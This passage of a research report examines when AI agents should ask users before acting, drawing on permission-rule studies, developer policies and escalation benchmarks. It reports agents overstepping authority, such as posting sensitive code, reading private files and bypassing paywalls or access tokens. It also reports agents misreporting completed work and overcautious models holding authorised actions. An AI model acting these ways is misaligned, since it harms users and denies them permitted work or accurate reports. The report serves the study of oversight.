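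How narrow a class should be depends partly on the cost of asking. Suppose an unwanted purchase costs a user $20 on average and a question costs $1. If the user would object to one purchase in ten, allowing them all costs an average of $2 per purchase, so asking is cheaper. A narrower rule might allow only rides under $40 to places in the user's calendar. If the user would object to one of those in a hundred, allowing them costs an average of 20 cents each, so asking is no longer worth it. The user can commit to the narrow rule because it will nearly always be right.

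Yan's experiment can't show that writing rules made people more permissive, because the three groups also differed in when people made their decisions, how many requests they saw and which actions ran without asking. People who chose "never" for a category saw no requests in it, so the approval rates in the table leave out some of the most cautious people. That omission can't explain the whole result, because even counting the automatic blocks, 60 percent of overreaching actions went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40 percent when people were asked about each action. People who had set their own rules may have been more permissive because they trusted the assistant to stay within them, but Yan did not ask participants for their reasons.

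Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random either, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the standing-rules group, to bring it closer in size to the others. Among those who joined earlier, standing rules were 25.0 points below approval of each action, a somewhat larger gap, but only 16 of these people had used standing rules.

The approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, but a user who reads a clear request and agrees has authorised the action. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, which many travellers would find helpful. The money and messages were also imaginary, so participants lost nothing by agreeing. Some approvals may not have reflected settled wishes, since participants approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never do. But they may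 have sensibly changed their minds about a particular case. The experiment gives better evidence that "ask" is a weak barrier than that users approved things they didn't want.

"Ask" rules also saved little effort. People with standing rules saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but five of the requests they avoided were for actions that ran automatically for the whole group, so their own rules removed only about two requests per person. Setting the rules took about 31 seconds. The total time was 129 seconds, compared with 142 for people who approved every action, but this difference is too small to be reliable. The saving would grow if people kept the same rules for weeks, since they would set them only once.

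### Rules that are too broad to protect anyone

Yan's participants had never had to answer the requests that their "ask" rules would produce. Programmers who have dealt with such requests often go to the opposite extreme and allow almost everything. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that skip approval. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any command and another 43 percent allow any program in a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. Someone who only wanted to stop approving test runs may also have given the agent permission to delete a project.

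These rules fail the test for valid advance permission, because the class of actions they cover has no real boundary and few users could foresee what it includes. For that reason, Claude Code's automated check suspends them while it is on, but keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. Suspending the broad rules overrides the user's explicit choice, but is easier to defend because they apply again if the user switches the check off.

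Salerno and colleagues found out why programmers have trouble writing better rules. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. Practitioners judged a request by its risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. The same command can be harmless on a test machine and disastrous on a live system, so a rule that names only the command leaves out much of what they consider. They also didn't rely on rules alone; some set limits in advance, some watched the agent work and some checked the result afterwards. How closely they looked depended on the importance of the task and the time available.

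An agent could instead learn rules from what its user approves. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only mean that the user is tired. Yan suggests that the agent use the pattern to propose a narrower rule, for example that it may message one particular colleague without asking but must still ask about new recipients. The user then has to confirm the rule, and a tired user may do so as carelessly as they approved everything else, so the agent should propose it at a quiet moment and give examples of what it would allow. Yan also recommends showing people who are about to choose "ask" how often the agent would ask them, much as the Danish app did.

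Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents and found few ways for users to set limits this precise. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action that needed a permission, and they found no way to approve a class of actions beforehand. In agent mode, where it controls a remote browser, they could not set any permissions, and it opened Gmail without the approval it needed in chat. The Claude chatbot let them mark each tool "always allow", "needs approval" or "blocked". But under "needs approval" it once created an email draft without asking, and when they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. Creating a draft may well have been within its implied authority, but the setting led users to expect Claude to ask, and they could not stop it from inferring permission without blocking the tool.

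Researchers' proposals have different gaps. Michael and Roesner found that none of 21 systems combined low effort for the user, rules expressed in a precise formal way, and predictable enforcement that doesn't rely on a language model's judgement. These aims conflict because people find it easiest to write rules in ordinary language, but a person or a model then has to decide what "don't share anything personal" covers. In tests on 120 software tools, Yan's classifier, which sorted tools by their consequences, would have let through 14 percent of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

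### What developers have decided already

Users don't have to set a rule for every decision, because developers have already set some rules for everyone. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent for help buying the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and ends up with an expensive ticket to Japan. The company running the agent could have prevented this by requiring approval for purchases, and the airline could have prevented it by requiring a human's consent, without either knowing anything about the user.

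Developers name few specific acts in their general guidance. In Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith give top priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight. Under the constitution, Claude should also take special care before a potentially destructive action, because pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile then. The reasoning is the same as for the cost rule, but the model has to judge what counts as destructive.

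*Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI expects its models to fill in missing details themselves while controlling their effects on the world. In the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes between misunderstanding what the user wants and understanding the task but carrying it out badly. To avoid misunderstandings, the model should work out which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and ask about them where appropriate. These can include harmless-looking choices as well as destructive acts, since either can rest on a wrong assumption.

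Claude Code's automated check has the most concrete list. A user's own "deny" and "ask" rules apply before the check, as Anthropic explains in its documentation. Reading files and editing them within the project need no review. The check then examines most other actions against more than twenty rules, which Anthropic sorts into four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside, for example by deleting cloud storage in bulk
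- weakening security, for example by switching off logs or changing the agent's own permissions
- acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an unknown source or a service the user never mentioned
- avoiding review or affecting other people, for example by changing a live system or stopping a job that somebody else started

The check treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the check blocks the cancellation because the user never identified that job.

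The user can't approve some actions at all while the check is on. It is designed never to let the agent send code or passwords to an outside party, so a user who wants this has to switch modes or run the command personally. In *The Interposition Problem*, Valente (2026) proposes that European law forbid agents to take certain actions on their own even if the user consents. These include public statements with serious consequences, irreversible medical decisions and binding contracts. The list is too broad as it stands. A plane ticket is a binding contract, so an agent could never book one without fresh approval, even though the law has long let people authorise human agents to sign contracts for them. A ban also takes away the user's right to decide how much to delegate.

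A developer who writes one set of rules for everyone also decides how many needless interruptions users must accept. Anthropic's check first applies a fast filter, which wrongly stopped 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees. A slower second stage reduced this to 0.4 percent, but raised the share of excessive actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent. A user with an irreplaceable archive might have preferred the fast filter alone.

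### What the lists catch and what they miss

Developers' rules and Yan's four categories largely overlap, covering deletion, spending, publication and private data. These are mostly choices that a reasonable person would want to make themselves, since they are hard to undo, cost money or expose the user to others. A list like this can therefore supply much of the minimum set of questions that an agent asks every user. Current models also follow explicit rules almost perfectly in tests, so most of the difficulty is with decisions the rules don't cover.

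Lists still produce unnecessary questions, because they sort actions by type rather than by whether the user would care. In Yan's experiment, the automated reviewer referred three necessary actions to the user: booking the ride the user had asked for, moving an obviously promotional email to the trash and deleting a duplicate file. A reasonable person would hardly want to be asked about the last two.

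What the lists miss shows up in the five choices on the wedding trip:

| Choice | Would a typical list apply? | What the list could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Seat row | Only if the seat costs extra | A bad knee that makes the row important |
| Non-refundable fare | Yes, when the agent pays | The refund terms, if the request shows only a price |
| Saturday flight | Only when the agent pays | That the family can't travel that day |
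| Passport numbers for a reseller | Yes | That this family trusts the reseller, or would never use one |
| Message to the host | Yes, if the list covers all messages | That the family wants its plans to stay private |

Michael and Roesner use almost the same passport example. A developer might stop an agent from sending passport details to any site except a recognised airline's. This rule would frustrate travellers who want to use a specialist booking service and would not satisfy those who never want an agent to share their passport details. Users can correct such a rule if the product lets them, because they can see that it concerns something they care about.

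No rule on any of these lists mentions the day of the week. If the family has told the agent that it may buy any flight within the budget, the agent can book and pay for a Saturday flight without asking and without breaking a rule. The family could have prevented this by saying "no Saturday flights", but people who have always kept the Sabbath may not think to say so. Valente proposes that an agent consider whether an action expresses something essential about who the user is, and OpenAI raises a similar concern more plainly when it refers to assumptions about the user's goals. Either criterion would apply to the Saturday flight, provided the agent realises that it has assumed the family can travel that day.

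## Do AI agents recognise the decisions their users would want to make?

An agent that never notices it has assumed the family can fly on Saturday will book the flight without asking. The agent that needs the check is also the one that decides whether to call for it, so if it underrates a choice, it sends no message and the family has no reason to look. It can underrate a choice in at least five ways:

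- It may lack the fact that makes the choice matter, such as the family's religion.
- It may overrate its own accuracy and treat a guess about what the family wants as nearly certain.
- The task may draw it on. To an agent trying to finish a booking, a form that asks for passport numbers is an obstacle, and filling it in removes the obstacle.
- It may split one large choice into steps that each look minor, like the seat and bag charges that come to $480.
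- It may lose an instruction, as probably happened to the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email.

These failures need different remedies. If the agent lacks a fact, it should ask the user more questions at the start. Better judgment about which choices matter won't restore an instruction that the software has dropped from its memory.

### Judging a proposed action

The simplest test is to show a model one proposed action and ask whether an agent should take it. Pochampally did this with ten models, showing each one 156 short scenarios five times. The models could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the same scenarios.

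Individual models acted in 20.2 to 58.8 percent of the cases where most of the students would have stopped, and stopped in 19.4 to 29.0 percent of the cases where most would have acted. The models therefore differed much more in how often they wrongly went ahead than in how often they needlessly stopped.

To find out what the models were reacting to, Pochampally wrote 48 pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ in only one feature. In one pair, the agent proposes to move a meeting. The user asked for the move in one version, but in the other the user only asked the agent to look for conflicts in the calendar.

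| Change to the scenario | Effect on how often models acted, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user no longer requests the action | Down 78.3 to 100 |
| The action becomes irreversible | Down 16.7 to 63.3 |
| A mistake becomes more costly | Down 0 to 65.0 |
| Other people will see the result | Between down 16.7 and up 1.7 |

The models were stricter than the students about actions nobody had requested. For such actions, the students' votes for acting fell only from 80.6 to 52.8 percent, and most students would still have acted in 8 of the 12 cases. Whether other people would see the result made little difference to the models. They would probably hold back the wedding message because the family didn't ask for it, not because the host would read it. If the family had vaguely told the agent to "tie up any loose ends", the agent might have had little reason not to send it.

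The effects of cost and reversibility are less certain, because 13 of the 24 pairs that varied those features also changed something else. When Pochampally excluded those 13 pairs, the effect of higher stakes shrank from 41.7 to 12.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol but grew to 100 points for Claude Opus 4.8.

The students' answers are also an unreliable reference. All three students agreed on 79 scenarios, two agreed on 70, and the other seven had no majority. On whether to act, their agreement was 0.543, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Pochampally compared each student with the other two, they agreed on 74 to 80 percent of scenarios. The best model matched the majority 73.4 percent of the time, so it was not far behind a student. But three technically trained students can at best represent the reasonable-person standard. None of the four features concerns what matters to a particular user,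 so the test provides little evidence about individual preferences, such as those about Saturday flights.

A high score doesn't show that a model has understood the scenarios. Pochampally wrote a simple program that looks for 15 phrases suggesting missing information and 14 words suggesting risk. It agreed with the students 69.1 percent of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19 percent), while the models responded as intended in 46 to 71 percent. Pochampally wrote the program after seeing the scenarios, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

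### From judging to acting

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. The models had to work out the action themselves and could ask the user a question at any point. Every model asked less often than it had when judging the scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that agreed most with the students, had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5 percent of its judgments, but it ended only 4.2 percent of the tasks with a question.

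This is the most worrying result in the study, because a deployed agent has to act. Its cause is unclear. In the second test, nobody showed the model a proposed action or mentioned permission, and the answer format was different. Any of these changes could have made the model ask less often.

When the models did ask, nearly half of their questions needed more than a plain "yes" in reply. Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" to 227 questions. The models then acted after 97.5 percent of the 120 simple permission questions, but after 75 percent of the questions that also asked for information.

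In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on longer tasks. They built 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and office work, based on 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. For each task, they specified what the user had asked for and which actions would go too far. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. One agent found the correct fix but also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

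Zhang and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, the software that turns a model into an agent. In the simulated environment, the agent was technically able to take a forbidden action but could always finish the task without it. The agent did something outside its authority in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the 24 combinations.

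Several of the obvious explanations don't fit the results:

- Lack of ability doesn't explain them, because agents also overstepped in 19.1 percent of the runs in which they completed the task.
- More reasoning made no overall difference. The rate was 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort.
- Attackers weren't the main cause. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.6 percent of runs when someone had planted malicious instructions and in 23.5 percent when they faced only ordinary pressures.
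- The agents weren't just careless about harmless acts. They overstepped at similar rates whether or not the act would directly damage safety or privacy (17.9 and 20.8 percent).

The results for ordinary pressures fit the idea that the task itself leads agents to keep going. In one run, a user asked for the quarter's target figure, and the agent searched outside its workspace and read a private finance file. It ran out of steps before finishing the task.

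Zhang and colleagues started from cases where agents had already gone wrong and built pressure into the tasks, so one in five is not the rate to expect on everyday errands. However, they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others.

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in Zhang and colleagues' test than in Pochampally's. It had the lowest rate of overstepping of the four models in Zhang's test, but when judging proposed actions in Pochampally's, it went ahead in 54.8 percent of the cases where the students would have stopped. Zhang and colleagues mainly tested whether agents stay within what the user asked for, and models responded most strongly to that feature in Pochampally's pairs. A model can respect the limits of a request and still give too little weight to the cost of a choice within them, such as buying a non-refundable fare.

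### Does asking keep agents within their authority?

In 31.8 percent of the runs, the agent consulted the simulated user before it finished the task. It overstepped in 14.0 percent of those runs and 21.6 percent of the others. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task.

This is a correlation, because the agents chose when to ask. An instruction with clearly stated limits might both prompt an agent to ask and discourage it from overstepping, even if asking itself has no effect. The adjustment accounts for broad areas such as travel or finance but not for the wording of each task. To find out whether asking helps, researchers would have to run the same tasks twice and randomly assign which runs require a question and which prevent one.

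It's still plausible that asking helps, because the simulated user refused any forbidden action that an agent proposed. But the user never mentioned the limit unprompted, so an agent could ask which report to use and then email it to someone without permission. This may be why agents exceeded the limit in one run in seven, even after asking a question.

### Agents that work around restrictions

Developers have also seen agents overstep their limits outside such tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic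 Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

A restriction is often a sign that someone else should make the decision. When a service charges a fee, the user should decide whether to pay it, and when data requires an access token, its owner wants to choose who sees it. An agent that treats such restrictions as purely technical obstacles will look for a way around them when it should ask.

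Recognising the danger may not stop an agent either. Anthropic assessed more serious cybersecurity incidents and found that its models had only tried to solve the exercises they were given. When researchers edited one record so that the exercise looked less like a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

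Tests may also make agents look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised its success rate if the description was right and lowered it if the description was wrong. Some test failures may therefore happen because models misjudge what the tester wants. This is a reason to distrust the exact rates in all of these studies, but it doesn't explain why the rate of asking fell so sharply between Pochampally's two tests, since both were artificial.

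### Hidden thresholds

Even an agent that notices a choice has to decide how confident it must be to act without asking. Under the cost rule, this threshold should depend on how much worse a mistake is than a question. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds that eight models use when nobody tells them how bad a mistake or a question would be.

Each model predicted real human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan or which of two films someone had preferred. The researchers also told the model how often a simple statistical rule was right in similar cases, for example 91 percent of the time. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The researchers varied the stated accuracy to estimate the level at which each model would escalate half the time.

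This threshold was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100 percent, so by this estimate they would escalate more than half the time even if the rule were always right. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold.

Under the cost rule, a threshold of 53 percent is right if a mistake is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.53), or about 2.1, times as bad as a question, and a threshold of 91 percent is right if a mistake is about 11 times as bad. Neither threshold suits the wedding trip, where only the fare is worth a question. The agent was 90 percent sure about the fare and 80 percent sure about the seats, so it would ask about neither with the lower threshold and about both with the higher one.

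The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. When they weren't told their accuracy, they overestimated it in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66 percent). GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at 80 percent, close to the actual 78, but this average hid large errors. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on some loan applications and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some offensive comments.

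Instructions and training both improved the models' choices between acting and escalating. When the researchers told the models that a mistake was four times as bad as a question and let them reason for longer, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 64.7 to 87.1 percent. The share for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, rose from 62.0 to 78.8 percent, though neither change alone helped it much. The researchers then trained Qwen on worked examples of the calculation that weighs mistakes against questions, and it chose almost perfectly, even on films, which its training had not included.

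But the trained model depended on the accuracy figure in the prompt. Without it, the model made up a figure, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and its score fell to about 84 percent. When a mistake was four times as bad as asking a question, the right choice depended most on the exact figure, and the score fell to between 48 and 68 percent. The training had taught the model to do the arithmetic but not to estimate how often it was wrong. A booking agent would have to make that kind of estimate itself, because nobody can give it the probability that a particular family will object to a Saturday flight.

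The same limit may explain why extra reasoning helped here but not in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Reasoning helps a model use information it has been given, but an agent in the middle of a task first has to notice that there is a decision to make.

### What users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) looked for such failures in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Using a language model, the study found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected. In 276 of these, the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, in 81 it asked when it should have gone ahead, and in another 498 it did work outside the task.

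The three-to-one ratio of under-escalation to over-escalation in these posts may not hold for agent use in general, because people are more likely to write a post about a deleted database than about an unnecessary question. Most of the communities were for programmers, and the language model that sorted the posts was set up to avoid false alarms, so it missed about a third of the failures.

Mittal and colleagues checked the posts against a survey of 73 experienced users, who read short descriptions of failures and said whether they had experienced them. How often people posted about a type of failure had essentially no correlation with how many participants had experienced it. Participants rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at 1.9 out of 5. They considered acting without asking more serious and also hard to notice. The posts could therefore also understate under-escalation,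 because users can't complain about choices they don't know the agent made.

The most common complaints relevant to escalation were about instructions. Users reported 863 cases of agents ignoring an explicit instruction and 763 of agents departing from an agreed or expected course. These complaints, together with those about two rarer problems, fell from 31 to 21 percent of the monthly total over the 18 months. Agents may have become better at following instructions, or users may have complained more about other problems.

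### Evidence that agents stop too often

In some tests, by contrast, models err mostly by being too cautious. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) gave models 106 descriptions of an agent about to act at work, together with the available evidence, and asked whether the agent should go ahead or hold for review. It tested 30 versions of models, counting each level of reasoning separately. The models held 28.1 percent of the actions that should have gone ahead but let through only 1.0 percent of those that should have waited.

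Many of the needless holds came from cases that resembled a well-known scandal. In one scenario, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 versions held the notices. In the matching scenario, the agent has a single notice to send, and signed records confirm that the debt is real and the procedure lawful. Twenty-four of the 30 still held it. According to Pochampally, *AgentBoundary* (2026) similarly found that models were good at blocking unauthorised actions but often refused authorised ones that looked risky.

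Three of the models that Serdar and Mertayak tested were also run on Pochampally's test, so their results can be compared directly. In the table, the ambiguous cases are Pochampally's, and the documented cases, which come with evidence, are Serdar and Mertayak's.

| Model | Wrongly went ahead, ambiguous cases | Wrongly went ahead, documented cases | Wrongly stopped, ambiguous cases | Wrongly stopped, documented cases |
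|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 2% | 20.9% | 20–24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.3% | 0% | 23.5% | 39–41% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 0% | 25.8% | 21–23% |

The same models appear reckless in one test and cautious in the other, so the results depend a good deal on the cases used. Serdar and Mertayak's dangerous scenarios mostly come from notorious incidents and include the warning signs in the evidence. Pochampally's are everyday actions that nobody has clearly permitted or forbidden, which are closer to the choices on a wedding trip. The tests also differed in who decided the right answers.

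Serdar and Mertayak acknowledge that they may have written harder scenarios for the actions that should go ahead, which would exaggerate the difference between needless holds and dangerous approvals. Under Serdar and Mertayak's labels, models scored 34.6 points worse on the harmless lookalikes than on the original incidents, but they scored only about 4 points worse when the right answer was the majority choice of three independent raters. The difference between the two kinds of error, however, stayed large in every recalculation.

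Agents can therefore ask needlessly when they see a familiar sign of danger, and fail to ask about a choice that has no such sign. Making an agent more cautious in general would lead it to ask more needless questions about cleared debt notices, but would do little to make it ask about the Saturday flight.

### Can rules or a second model catch what the agent misses?

Models judge very well when to ask if they have a written rule that covers the case, but somebody has to think of the rule first. When Pochampally gave three models an explicit policy, their accuracy was between 97.3 and 100 percent, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. All six errors were needless questions. The models made no mistakes in 17 decisions adapted from a test of retail agents. The same models had done far worse on ambiguous requests, so they can follow a rule about asking but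 are poor at working one out themselves.

Software can enforce some rules without relying on the model's judgment. A program that keeps a running total of extras can stop the agent at $200, however small each charge is. It can also store the user's limits outside the conversation and check them before every purchase, so they still apply after the agent's memory of the session is condensed. These measures handle decisions split into small steps and lost instructions more reliably than training is likely to. Few of the tests cover either problem well, because their tasks are short.

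A separate reviewer, such as the automated check in Claude Code or the one in OpenAI's programming agent, may also catch what the agent misses. Pochampally's results give some reason to expect this to work, because models chose to ask the user much more often when someone showed them a proposed action than when they were carrying out the task. A reviewer is always shown a proposed action. It also isn't trying to finish the task, so it is less likely to favour continuing without asking.

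A reviewer helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent overlooks 40 percent of the choices it should escalate, and the reviewer would overlook 20 percent. Both will miss 8 percent (0.4 × 0.2) if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20 percent if the reviewer overlooks only choices that the agent also overlooks. For example, if two models read the same record and it doesn't mention that the user keeps the Sabbath, both will probably fail to escalate a Saturday flight. The reviewer needs information that the agent may have lost or ignored, such as the user's original words and the total spent so far.

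Needless holds can also outnumber useful ones. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions need the user's approval, a reviewer that wrongly holds 28.1 percent of the rest will stop about 278 harmless actions. At the 0.4 percent rate that Anthropic measured for its own check on ordinary work, it would stop about four. The 28.1 percent rate comes from cases chosen to look alarming, so an ordinary user would probably see a rate much closer to 0.4 percent. But the setting that produced the lower rate also let through more of the actions that went too far.

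### Treating doubt as a reason to ask

An agent can be unsure both which option is best and whether the choice matters. Suppose it thinks there's a 98 percent chance that the day of the flight makes no difference to the family and a 2 percent chance that a Saturday departure makes the $1,600 ticket useless. If it considers only the likelier possibility, it expects to lose nothing and buys the ticket without asking. If it weighs both, it expects buying without asking to lose 0.02 × $1,600 = $32, well over the $5 cost of a question, so it asks.

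If the agent did this for every decision, it would go back to constantly asking questions. Doing this makes sense for choices that are expensive or hard to undo, or when the agent can add the doubtful point to a message it already has to send.

The method also depends on the agent having a doubt. Since models tend to overrate their accuracy, an agent's own confidence is a poor trigger for escalation. Features that software can check, such as a purchase with no refund or a recipient the agent has never contacted, would be safer. Before such a step, the agent could list what it has assumed about the user. The assumption "they can travel on 14 June" might not look worth checking, but adding that 14 June is a Saturday gives both the agent and the family a chance to notice a problem.

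### Checking afterwards

A review after the task can catch mistakes that are still reversible, though it can't retrieve the passport numbers. If the airline allows free cancellation for a day and the itinerary lists the choices the agent made without asking, the family has time to object to the Saturday flight.

The agent's own summary is weak evidence for such a review. In 679 of the complaints Mittal and colleagues collected, the agent had misreported what it had done. One user discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had. A survey participant had learned to inspect the code changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. Mittal and colleagues recommend that the software supply its own evidence, such as screenshots or a short replay.

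A developer could also show users a random sample of the actions their agents took without asking, and have them mark the ones they would have wanted to decide. This would show how often agents treat such decisions as too minor to ask about in ordinary use, and which kinds of decision are affected, so that the developer could add rules for those kinds. Complaints can't show this because they come only from users who noticed what the agent did.
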